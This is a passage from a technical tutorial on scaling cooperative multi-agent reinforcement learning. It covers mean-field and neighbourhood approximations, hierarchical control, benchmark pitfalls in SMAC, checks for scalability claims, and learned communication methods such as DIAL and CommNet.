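A shared policy network is the same size for a thousand robots as for ten, but a central critic grows with the number of robots. With 41 numbers per robot, as in the earlier example, each MADDPG critic for a thousand robots would take 41,000 inputs and would have to learn which of them matter. Methods for very large teams instead build in an assumption about what matters. Mean-field methods assume only the overall distribution of the other agents matters, neighbourhood methods assume only nearby agents matter, and hierarchical methods assume most coordination happens inside small groups.

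### Counting agents

Mean-field methods rely on the symmetry described earlier, in which only the number of agents making each move matters. A hundred robots with five possible moves each have about 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint actions but only 4,598,126 count vectors, which list how many robots make each move.

Counting saves less when agents also have local states, because the learner then has to count the agents in each combination of state and move. The last column of the table adds a single bit of state, whether the robot is carrying a shelf.

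| Robots | Joint actions | Count vectors, moves only | Count vectors, moves and carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 | 92,378 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4.6 million | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁶⁹⁸ | 42 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ |

If the state were each robot's position on a floor with 100 cells, a hundred robots would have about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ possible count vectors. In *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024) report that the computation needed for mean-field Q-learning grows roughly like n^(|S||A|), where n is the number of agents and |S| and |A| are the numbers of local states and actions. This is polynomial in the number of agents but exponential in |S||A|. A neural network can avoid the table by taking the proportions as inputs, though it still has to learn how they affect the value of each action.

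### The mean-field Q-function

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning. They start by assuming that agent j's action value is an average of pairwise terms, one for each of its Nⱼ neighbours:

Qⱼ(s, a) = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ)

They write each neighbour's action as a one-hot list and average these lists to get the mean action āⱼ. If three of a robot's four neighbours stay put and one moves left, the mean action is 0.75 for staying, 0.25 for left and 0 for the rest. Replacing each neighbour's action by the mean causes errors, but the first-order errors cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is a second-order term, which Yang and colleagues bound for smooth Q-functions. This gives

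Qⱼ(s, a) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ)

The agent learns this function almost as a lone Q-learner would:

Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ) + α (rⱼ + γ vⱼ(s′))

Here vⱼ(s′) is the average value of the next state under the agents' current policies. In one of the paper's examples, nine agents on a small grid each choose up or down, and an agent gets a reward of 2 if all four of its neighbours choose the same direction as it. This game has no next state, so the last term drops out. With α at 0.1 and a current estimate of 0.82, the reward raises the estimate to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.938.

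For the warehouse robots, the action inputs take ten numbers (five for the robot's own move and five for the mean) however many neighbours there are. Because the moves are discrete, a pairwise value is a table with one entry per neighbour's move, and averaging these entries over the neighbours gives exactly a linear function of the mean action. The second-order term is therefore a smaller problem than the loss of information about which neighbour did what. Suppose a robot with one neighbour on each side wants to step left. The cell is free if the left neighbour moves left and the right one stays, but occupied if the right neighbour moves left and the left one stays. The mean action is the same in both cases, so the robot can only learn a value somewhere between success and failure.

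Yang and colleagues prove that learning converges to a Nash equilibrium under strong conditions. One is that every one-step game met during training has either a global optimum or a saddle point, a particular kind of balanced solution. They found that learning also converged in practice without this condition. Each agent needs to observe its neighbours' recent moves, because its policy takes their mean action as an input.

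### One planner for a whole population

In mean-field control, a single planner chooses one policy for all agents to maximise the average reward. (Mean-field games are the counterpart for self-interested agents.) Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as replacing many weakly interacting agents with one representative agent and the distribution of the population. The planner then faces a single-agent problem, but the state in that problem is a probability distribution.

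The approximation improves as the team grows, because individual randomness averages out. If each of 100 robots independently picks the north door half the time, the proportion going north typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05. With 10,000 robots, it typically differs by about 0.005. Anand and colleagues put the error of such methods at about 1/√n for n agents, so having a hundred times as many agents makes the error about ten times smaller.

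Randomness that affects all agents at once doesn't average out as the population grows. If a power failure closes the north door, every robot goes south, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. Carmona and Laurière stress that such common noise keeps a population correlated even in the infinite limit. The policy therefore has to respond to the current distribution of agents instead of following a fixed plan for the average case.

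### Sampling a few agents

A learner can save more by ignoring most of the team. Anand and colleagues study one global agent, such as a dispatcher, with n interchangeable local agents. Each local agent's next state depends only on its own state and move and on the dispatcher's state. The reward is a part for the dispatcher plus the average of the local agents' parts. Their method has two stages:

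1. In training, the algorithm learns a Q-function for a small team made up of the dispatcher and k local agents, as if the others didn't exist.
2. In execution, the dispatcher observes a fresh random sample of k local agents at every step and uses the learned policy to choose its action. Each local agent does the same with a sample of k − 1 others.

With k = 10 and the ten combinations of carrying and moving, there are 92,378 count vectors to learn about, even if the team has a million members. The gap between this policy and the best possible one shrinks like 1/√k, and the guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows.

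The guarantee is more useful for showing how quickly the bound shrinks as k grows than for its exact value. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the dispatcher has five actions, and each local agent has two states and five moves. No policy can then fall more than 10 short of the best, but in a very large team the bound drops below 10 only when k reaches about 2,800. The experiments are more encouraging, since the policies improved steadily as k increased.

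A random sample can also miss the one agent that matters. In a team of 1,000 robots, a sample of ten has a 1% chance of including any particular robot. If one robot has broken down in the only exit, the dispatcher will usually act as if the exit were clear.

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, restrict information further. The dispatcher can never observe more than k local agents, and a local agent sees only its own state and the dispatcher's. The algorithm alternates between improving the dispatcher's policy and improving the local agents' shared policy, holding the other fixed each time. It reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of about 1/√k. The best joint policy may depend on the states of all agents, which no single agent can see, and the equilibrium itself may be poor, as when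 two robots keep taking the long aisle.

### Ignoring distant agents

Averages suit crowds in which everyone affects everyone else a little. But in many networks, such as roads or radio links, an agent depends heavily on a few others. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) represent such a team as a graph. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent has its own reward and policy, both based on local information, and the team's reward is the average of the individual rewards. The agents within κ links of agent i form its κ-hop neighbourhood.

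Their exponential decay condition limits how much the rest of the team can matter. Take two situations, (s, a) and (s′, a′), that differ only outside agent i's κ-hop neighbourhood. The condition requires that

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c ρ^(κ+1)

for some constant c and some ρ below 1. If it holds, a truncated Q-function that takes only the neighbourhood's states and actions has an error no larger than this. On a line of robots, a two-hop neighbourhood holds five robots and 3,125 joint actions, whether the line has ten robots or ten thousand.

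In this model the condition always holds with ρ = γ. When policies and dynamics are local, influence travels one link per step, as *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) explains in detail. A robot three links away therefore can't affect agent i's reward before step 3. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the discounted rewards from step 3 onwards add up to at most r̄γ³/(1 − γ). *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) gives the general bound, r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

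During training, each agent's critic learns the truncated Q-function with an ordinary one-step update. The agent then adjusts its policy using the truncated values of every agent in its neighbourhood. Agents therefore need to communicate over κ links during training, but not during execution. With κ = 0, the method reduces to independent learning. In general, the method approaches policies that small changes no longer improve, though other policies may still be better.

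The general bound is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.9 and r̄ = 1, values lie between 0 and 10, and a two-hop neighbourhood guarantees an error of at most 7.29. Getting the bound below 1 requires κ = 21. For robots on a line, that neighbourhood contains 43 robots, with about 10³⁰ joint actions. Truncation works much better if the effects of past states and actions fade quickly. Suppose that, after t steps, each agent's distribution over states and actions is within 0.5ᵗ of its long-run distribution. The bound from Qu and colleagues for a two-hop neighbourhood then falls to 0.33.

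Several things can break the method:

- **Dense connections.** On an open floor where each robot has four neighbours, a two-hop neighbourhood holds 13 robots and 1.2 billion joint actions. In a graph where everyone is linked to everyone, one hop covers the whole team.
- **Hubs.** If every robot depends on one dispatcher, any two robots are at most two links apart.
- **Shortcuts.** If robots act on broadcast messages, influence can cross the floor in one step.
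- **Indivisible rewards.** A bonus that the team earns only if every order leaves on time doesn't split into local parts.

Warehouse robots' neighbours change as they move, so *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) recomputes them at every step. In its version of MADDPG, each critic takes input from its own agent and the k nearest others. With k = 2 and 41 numbers per robot, each critic has 123 inputs for a team of any size. The algorithm has to compute the distance between every pair of robots, or 499,500 distances for a thousand robots, but this takes far less computation than feeding 41,000 inputs into each of a thousand critics.

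Jensen and Goppelsroeder kept k at 2 and trained teams of 3 to 9 agents to spread out over a set of landmarks. Agents trained with the smaller critic earned at least as much reward as those trained with ordinary MADDPG. The advantage was largest with five agents and shrank with more, and they expect ordinary MADDPG to do better in large enough teams because the smaller critic discards too much information. The smaller critic's speed advantage widened beyond 45 agents, but they measured rewards only on the small teams, so they did not show that large teams learn well with it.

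### Managers and groups

Under hierarchical control, a manager observes a broad summary of the situation and gives each group a goal that lasts for many steps, such as clearing one zone of the warehouse. The workers choose their own moves to reach it. Suppose a manager assigns each of ten groups of ten robots to one of four zones. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments, and each group has 9,765,625 joint actions. Both numbers are far smaller than the 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint actions of the whole team.

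The saving comes from leaving out the connections between groups. A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, of which only 450 are inside a group, so the manager has to use its goals to coordinate any important interactions among the other 4,500. Suppose two groups can each earn 10 by using the central aisle alone or 7 by going round the side. If both use the central aisle, they jam and each earns 2. Groups that plan separately both choose the central aisle and earn 4 in total, while sending one group round the side would earn 17.

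A manager can prevent this only if its summary shows that both groups need the aisle and its goals can specify a route. If it issues goals every 20 steps, an unexpected jam may last that long. The manager also can't help when two robots from different groups meet at a doorway, because they have to coordinate step by step.

Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) review several systems in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, and some of the tests were small. In one system, a top-level controller assigns subtasks to pairs of lower controllers, and its limitations appear beyond six controllers. Another trains a manager to set subgoals for workers, who first practise on subgoals from a fixed list. Such lists are also a weakness. Feng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to attend and reorder* that many grouped and hierarchical methods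 depend on hand-designed roles and subtask lengths, and that this limits them in large teams.

### What the largest runs had in common

The number of agents is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Geng and colleagues point out that some benchmarks with few agents are harder to scale than others with many, because difficulty also depends on how much the agents rely on one another.

The building controllers from the section on central training are a good example. In this May 2026 study, *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, each building decides how much power to draw from the grid and from its battery. It tries to keep its bill low, while the buildings' total use has to stay under a limit. A number that works like a price on grid power coordinates them:

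1. Each of the two policies trains alone for a million steps, with the price as an extra input that varies between 0 and 15. The policy learns how to respond to any price.
2. In use, each building raises its own price when it draws more than its share of the limit and lowers it when it draws less.
3. Each building then moves its price slightly towards the average of its neighbours' prices.

For example, suppose a building has a price of 1.50 and a share of 6 kilowatt-hours. If it draws 8 kilowatt-hours, it raises its price by 0.01 × 2, to 1.52. If its neighbours' prices average 1.40, it then moves its price 1% of the way towards that average, to about 1.519.

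With seven buildings, this cost 0.086% more than a central controller that set one price from perfect information, and both methods stayed within the limit in all ten runs. Without comparing prices, the buildings met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. Fixed penalties were a poor substitute, since only 7 of the 414 combinations tested gave workable behaviour.

When the same policies ran on up to 1,000 buildings, running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the prices converged to a common value. The comparison with the central controller covers only the seven-building case.

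This design works because the buildings have separable dynamics, meaning no building's choice changes another's demand or battery. Only the total links them, and a single number can represent it. A thousand buildings are therefore closer to a thousand copies of a single-agent problem with a shared budget than to a tightly coupled team such as the warehouse robots. The paper also lists earlier constrained methods that let agents affect one another's states, and the largest experiments for those methods had between 5 and 20 agents.

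Feng and colleagues tested agents that do affect one another, in StarCraft battles with up to hundreds of units. Their method uses attention to score how relevant each observed unit is, then sorts each agent's observations by those scores, so the order in which the game lists the units no longer matters. This removes a lot of duplication, because ten units can be listed in 3,628,800 different orders. The method also adjusts its attention according to the agent's internal state. With one set of hyperparameters, it beat leading methods on battles of every size tested. This is better evidence for coupled tasks than the building study, although StarCraft armies consist of a few types of similar units, and each unit deals mainly with those nearby.

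### Choosing an approximation

A designer can check the assumptions in a simulator before training the full team. For each check, the designer starts from saved states and compares runs that use the same policies and random seed.

1. Are the agents interchangeable? Swap the moves of two robots, but leave the robots where they are. If the rewards hardly change, a critic can use the mean action. If swapping matters only between types, such as lifters and carriers, count each type separately.
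2. Is influence local? Change one robot's move and record how much the rewards of other robots change at one link, two links and so on. If the effect soon disappears, give each critic a neighbourhood that reaches about that far.
3. Does one agent matter to all? Freeze each robot in turn and see whether rewards fall across the whole floor. An average or a random sample would hide such an agent, so put its state and action into every critic's input and approximate only the others.

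If the agents are not interchangeable and their effects are not local, managers may still work, provided the team divides into groups that rarely interfere with each other.

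## Checking a claim that a method scales

"Scales to 100 agents" can mean that a method solved a harder problem than it did with ten agents, or that it solved ten copies of the same small problem. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that claims of scalability often don't specify whether the reward structure, the timing of actions, the mix of agent types and the agents' access to information stayed fixed as the team grew. A reader judging such a claim should first check what changed besides the number of agents.

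### Four kinds of growth

Adding agents during training makes a shared reward noisier and a central critic's input longer. Adding them only at run time avoids both problems, because designers train a few agents and then copy the policy to many. The building controllers that went from 7 to 1,000, for example, were added only at run time.

Crowding and how much agents depend on one another can change separately from the number of agents. If ten robots are placed at random on a warehouse floor of 400 cells, each has on average 0.18 others in its 3×3 view, ignoring the edges. With 100 robots on 4,000 cells, the average is 0.20, so a robot's surroundings look almost the same and a policy trained with ten robots may work unchanged. With 100 robots on the original 400 cells, the average is 2.0. Any given neighbouring cell then holds a robot a quarter of the time instead of 2%, and the policy has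 to cope with queues and standoffs that ten robots rarely met.

The larger floor is as easy as the small one only if it has ten times as many goals. With a single goal, all 100 robots head for the same cell, and the average trip is about three times as long.

Dependence is how much an agent's best move changes with what its teammates do. It can rise without adding robots, for example if the shelves become so heavy that each takes two robots to lift. Small increases in team size can also matter. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a planning benchmark for language-model agents, coordination got harder between two and four agents, although each agent kept the same skills.

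### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) came out in 2019 and soon became the most popular test of cooperative MARL. Each learning agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, and together the agents fight an army run by the game's built-in AI. QMIX, an earlier method, did best in the first experiments on SMAC's maps. Researchers then built more elaborate methods, such as RODE, in which agents learn to choose roles.

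In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO with shared weights could match or beat such methods on several hard maps with little tuning. Its median win rate was 80% on corridor (6 zealots against 24 zerglings), 60% with 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots, and 90% with 8 mixed units against 9. They compared these results with MAPPO scores of 0%, 9% and 80% from another group's concurrent work. The comparison suggested that MAPPO's central critic hurt its performance.

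In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) then tuned the PPO methods and QMIX over equally large sets of hyperparameters. They trained for up to 10 million steps with six random seeds. The table gives median win rates. The RODE scores come from RODE's own paper, which used fewer training steps.

| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX | RODE |
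|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 6 against 24 | 98% | 100% | 84% | 66% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84% | 88% | 9% | 78% |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 83% | 84% | 83% | 97% |
| 25 marines against 25 | 100% | 100% | 86% | not reported |
| 27 marines against 30 | 70% | 94% | 39% | 97% |

MAPPO's win rate on corridor had gone from 0% to 100%, with the same basic algorithm but different settings and critic inputs. The table also shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to difficulty. Independent PPO won every game with 25 marines but only 70% with 27, probably because its team was outnumbered by three, not because it had two more agents.

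The SMAC benchmark itself turned out to be weak. Each map always has the same unit types and starting positions, so a team might win by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this in *SMACv2* with policies that saw only the agent's identity and the time step. Trained with MAPPO, these policies did as well as normal ones on several maps, and they still won often with 27 marines against 30. Training failed to produce a good policy on only four maps.

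Three of those four are the hard maps where independent PPO did so well in 2020, so its scores there can't come from memorised moves alone. But on many other maps, a high win rate is weak evidence that agents respond to what they see, let alone to each other.

SMACv2 randomises each team's units and starting positions in every episode, and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. Policies that saw only the time step could not learn to win on any of its maps. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, which suggests that MAPPO's central critic added little. The win rate barely changed as teams grew from 5 to 20 units in even battles, but it dropped sharply when the enemy had extra units. Even battles, where both armies grow together, resemble the warehouse whose floor grows with its team.

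### What has changed since

Careful testing took a long time because simulators were slow. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) runs both the environments and the training on a graphics processor. The researchers trained QMIX 1,024 times on a simple task in 198 seconds, whereas one run with an older library took an hour and ten minutes. They also built SMAX, a fast approximation of SMAC and SMACv2.

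The speed comes from running many copies of a game at once. A single copy of one particle game ran at 5,500 steps per second, slower than the original's 83,000, but 10,000 copies together reached 40 million. Simulation is slower with larger teams. With 10,000 copies, the five-unit map ran at 2.7 million steps per second, while the map with 27 marines against 30 ran at 190,000.

Newer benchmarks test more varied skills. In 2025, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared established algorithms on tasks without enemies, including harder versions of the RWARE warehouse. Many methods that had led on StarCraft and football did worse than standard baselines on these tasks.

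Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested what agents need to do well in 37 scenarios. They trained independent PPO and MAPPO with and without memory, using ten seeds and tuning separately for each scenario. Memory improved returns in only 16 of the 37. It helped on all 12 SMAX maps but in none of the 16 layouts of the cooking game Overcooked.

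They also measured whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions. It did on six of nine SMAC-style maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps, so the redesign may not have made teammates' hidden information matter more. But three maps are a small sample, and the result describes what these PPO policies learned, not what the maps require of every method.

Results from 2026 suggest that the choice of benchmark still affects how methods rank. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its new method had a similar win rate to QMIX on SMACv2 but a slightly higher return, so a paper that reports only one of these measures could give a different impression. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found SMAX and two grid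 games considerably easier than RWARE, with performance levelling off at much smaller model sizes.

### Seven checks

1. Did the baselines get the same tuning effort? Suppose two methods are equally good, and the win rates from different settings scatter normally around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports the best will get about 79% on average, against 70% for a baseline run once. Published baselines do vary this much. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, list MAPPO at 55% on corridor, where the 2021 study had 100%. Differences in training length or code could explain the gap, but a new method that beats the 55% hasn't shown that it beats a well-tuned MAPPO.

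2. Is there an independent learner with shared weights? This is the cheapest method that copes with a growing team, and the SMACv2 results show that it can equal a central critic. Without it, nobody can tell whether the more complicated parts of a method helped. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, found no independent-learner baselines in their sample of 29 papers from 2022.

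3. Are there enough random seeds, with intervals? *GRASP* (2026) reports a win rate of 0.783 ± 0.360 for its method and 0.619 ± 0.345 for MAPPO on the map with 8 units against 9, from three seeds each. Runs of 99%, 99% and 37% would produce the first figure. If the ± values are standard deviations, as the table states, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.64 to 0.96, so the data can't show which method is better. It would take about 37 seeds per method for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend ten training runs with 95% intervals. For scores pooled over tasks, they recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so limits the effect of a few extreme runs.

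4. Does the paper report every map? Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, in which QMIX beat VDN over 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference disappeared, and VDN even appeared to learn from fewer samples. It also helps to train a policy that sees only the time step, as a high score means little on a map that such a policy can win.

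5. Are samples and wall-clock time separate? QMIX needed fewer samples than MAPPO on SMACv2, but in JaxMARL a PPO run on SMAX took 10 minutes and a Q-learning run took 60. For a team that trains in a fast simulator, time matters more. For robots that learn on a real floor, samples do. Gorsane and colleagues suggest 2 million steps for methods that reuse old data and 20 million for those, like PPO, that don't. Stopping early can reverse a ranking. With as many steps as RODE, MAPPO won 52% of games on the StarCraft map with ten units of three types, against RODE's 90%. With up to 10 million steps, it won 91%.

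6. Are there several values of n? In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, Yu and colleagues found that independent PPO scored 24.0 with two players and MAPPO 23.9. With five players, independent PPO fell to 20.8 and MAPPO only to 23.0. A test with two players would have missed the difference entirely. The reverse can happen when memory runs out. Rutherford and colleagues left the SMAX maps with more than ten units out of their comparison of PPO and Q-learning because the replay buffers took too much memory, so their overall scores don't cover large teams.

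7. Was there a test on an unseen n? A method trained at 10, 20 and 40 agents and tested at the same sizes shows that training works at those sizes. To learn whether a policy carries over, train it with 10 and 20 robots, then run it with 40 and compare it with a team trained from scratch at 40. The paper should state whether the policy ran unchanged, had some further training, or started again from nothing, since Hu and colleagues note that claims of generalisation often leave this out. Policies that rely on one-hot identities fail this test. The researcher should also vary the floor, because 40 robots on the same floor test crowding as well as team size.

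### An invented example

In a made-up example, researchers train a new method with four team sizes on the same 400-cell warehouse floor, with the same single goal each time.

| Robots | Shelves delivered per 1,000 steps | Deliveries per robot | Gain per added robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.0 | |
| 20 | 90 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 140 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 160 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In a team of 80, each robot delivers 60% less than it did in a team of ten, and the last 40 robots add only 20 deliveries in total. The paper could still say that its method "scales to 80 robots", because total deliveries keep rising. A company that pays for each robot would probably stop well before 80.

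The method may not be to blame for a drop in deliveries per robot. If the goal can accept one shelf every five steps, no team can deliver more than 200 shelves in 1,000 steps, which is 2.5 per robot with 80 robots. The fair comparison is therefore with that limit, or with a good hand-written planner on the same floor, rather than with the 5.0 per robot that ten robots achieved.

To find out whether team size or crowding causes the drop, the researcher can run 80 robots on a floor eight times as large with eight goals. If deliveries per robot return to about 5, crowding was the cause. The paper also needs a baseline at each team size. If independent PPO with shared weights delivers 158 shelves with 80 robots, the new method improves on it by two shelves.

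## Choosing and connecting a communication channel

A message can give an agent information it can't observe, or help agents settle on one of several equally good plans. It is worth estimating how much either use could help before designing a channel.

### How much a message can be worth

In the four-door task, the receiver assigns one door to each message it might receive. With m possible messages it can open at most m different doors, so its success rate is at most m/4. The best rate is 0.25 with no message, 0.5 with one bit (two messages), and 1 with two bits, so a third bit doesn't help.

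The second bit adds more reward than the first. Suppose each bit carries a reward penalty of 0.3. The pair's net reward is then 0.25 with no bits, 0.2 with one and 0.4 with two. A designer who tried only one bit would wrongly conclude that the channel isn't worth using.

Most tasks have no such formula, but a designer with a simulator can make an estimate by training the team twice, once with each agent seeing only its own observations and once with every agent seeing everyone's. No channel can beat the best policy that uses everyone's observations, so the gap in return between the two runs is an estimate of the most that messages about observations could add. The estimate is imperfect because longer inputs can make training harder.

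Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, trained simulated cars to cross a junction without colliding. Communication helped more as the cars' field of view shrank. With communication, even cars that could see nothing around them avoided collisions in about 90% of episodes.

If every agent sees all it needs, messages are useful only for coordination, and a fixed rule may coordinate the agents just as well. Two robots at a doorway don't need a channel if the lower-numbered one always goes first. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to reach two different goals on a 6×6 grid that both could see in full. The pair succeeded in 89.4% of episodes, and in 88.6% when a constant replaced every message.

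### What free communication changes

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011, first published in 2002), Pynadath and Tambe proved the result mentioned earlier, that agents do best to share all their observations when messages carry no penalty. If agents share everything, each can work out which messages any scheme that sends less would have produced, and act as it would have under that scheme. Full sharing therefore always does at least as well.

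A team that shares everything is in effect a single agent whose action is the joint action. Exact planning then drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same class as for one agent with partial observations. If the joint observation also reveals the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

That size still includes every joint action, and ten robots have 9,765,625 of them. Even with free communication, the team therefore needs value factorisation, separate policies or another way to avoid searching them all.

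The theorem also assumes that one message can carry a whole observation. If an observation is 36 numbers, each robot in a team of ten receives 324 numbers from its teammates at every step. In a team of a thousand, each receives 35,964, so real channels have to carry less.

### Symbols trained by reward, vectors trained by gradients

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two ways for agents to learn what to send. In one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is another action. Each agent uses deep Q-learning to learn one set of values for its moves, Q_u, and another for its symbols, Q_m, and picks the best move and the best symbol separately. With five moves and four symbols, the network needs 5 + 4 = 9 outputs instead of one for each of the 5 × 4 = 20 combinations. The agents train without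 a replay buffer because old experience would reflect codes that their partners no longer use.

The trouble with RIAL is how little the reward tells the sender. Suppose the receiver in the four-door task ignores the symbol. Every symbol then earns 0.25 on average, whichever door is open, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. The receiver, for its part, has no reason to attend to symbols that don't depend on the door. (The next section explains how a code can form anyway.)

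Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more information. During training, the sender outputs a real number that goes straight into the receiver's network. The algorithm calculates how the receiver's error would change if that number changed, and passes this gradient back to the sender's weights θ:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂m) × (∂m/∂θ)

Here L is the receiver's squared error and m is the message. Suppose the receiver estimates the value of opening door 1 as 0.2 + 0.5m, the message is 0.6, and door 1 is open. The estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1, and the error is 0.25. The derivative of the error with respect to m is −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5, so a larger message would have reduced the error. Training therefore raises the message the sender sends when it sees door 1. In RIAL, the sender would have learned only that the symbol it sent earned a reward of 1 this time.

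If the real channel carries bits, the trained messages must survive being turned into bits. DIAL handles this by processing each message differently in training and in use:

- In training, m̂ = logistic(m + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ.
- In use, m̂ = 1 if m > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With noise of σ = 2, a message of 0.5 typically comes out between 0.18 and 0.92, which gives the receiver almost no information. A message of 6 typically comes out between 0.98 and 1. The sender therefore learns to use large positive or negative values, which lose little when the threshold replaces them with 1 or 0. Foerster and colleagues found noise essential for success. At σ above 2, the channel reliably carries only about one bit per number, so a task with 16 possible messages needs four numbers.

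The first test was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. With three prisoners, DIAL and RIAL both found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without a channel, while DIAL with a shared network did best. In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to report the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn.

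DIAL needs a training phase in which gradients can pass between agents' networks, so robots that learn separately on a real floor can't use it. They can use RIAL, which can train each robot on its own data.

A third method, Gumbel-softmax, suits channels with more than two symbols. The sender has a score for each symbol, adds random noise of a particular kind (Gumbel noise), divides by a temperature τ and applies softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

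m = softmax((scores + noise)/τ)

If four noisy scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights at temperature τ = 1 are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. At τ = 0.1 the first weight is above 0.999, so the message is nearly a single symbol, but gradients can still pass through it. Lowering the temperature during training brings the messages close to what the real channel will carry. The HetNet system uses this method to make its messages binary, according to *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025).

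### Averaging or attention

When several messages arrive at once, the receiver needs an input of fixed size. CommNet, the method Sukhbaatar and colleagues used for the cars, takes the average. Agent j has an internal vector hⱼ, and in each round of communication it computes

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j

hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

where J is the number of agents and f is a network that all of them share. The same weights work for any team size, and gradients pass through the average, as in DIAL.

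Averaging messages can mislead the agents that receive them. For example, if two robots report positions (2, 10) and (10, 2), the average is (6, 6), where there is no robot. The robots can avoid this by each sending a longer message, a list of 100 numbers with a 1 for the robot's own cell and 0s elsewhere. The average then shows the share of robots in each cell, but not which robot is where.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested averaging on a game in which five agents, drawn from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers. The agents earn more when they pull more distinct levers, but each knows only its own number. CommNet trained by reward reached 0.94 of the maximum, compared with 0.59 for agents without communication. That baseline is weak, since agents pulling levers at random would average 0.67, but the gain from communication is still large.

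They also compared averaged vectors with discrete symbols trained by reward in three versions of the junction. The table gives the percentage of episodes with at least one collision.

| Version | No communication | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: two one-way roads | 15.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Standard: one four-way junction | 20.6 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Hard: four connected junctions | 26.9 | 28.2 | 22.5 |

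Symbols nearly matched vectors in the easy version but were useless in the hard one. The hard version used a different type of network, so its figures aren't comparable with the other two rows.

Attention lets each receiver weight messages by relevance. In TarMAC, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, a message consists of a signature k, which describes whom it concerns, and a value v, which holds the content. Receiver j produces a query qⱼ and computes

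αⱼᵢ = softmax over i of (qⱼ · kᵢ / √d)

cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

where d is the length of the signature. In one of their tasks, four agents searched a grid for shapes of particular colours. When agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to put most of its weight on agent 2's messages and later reached the spot.

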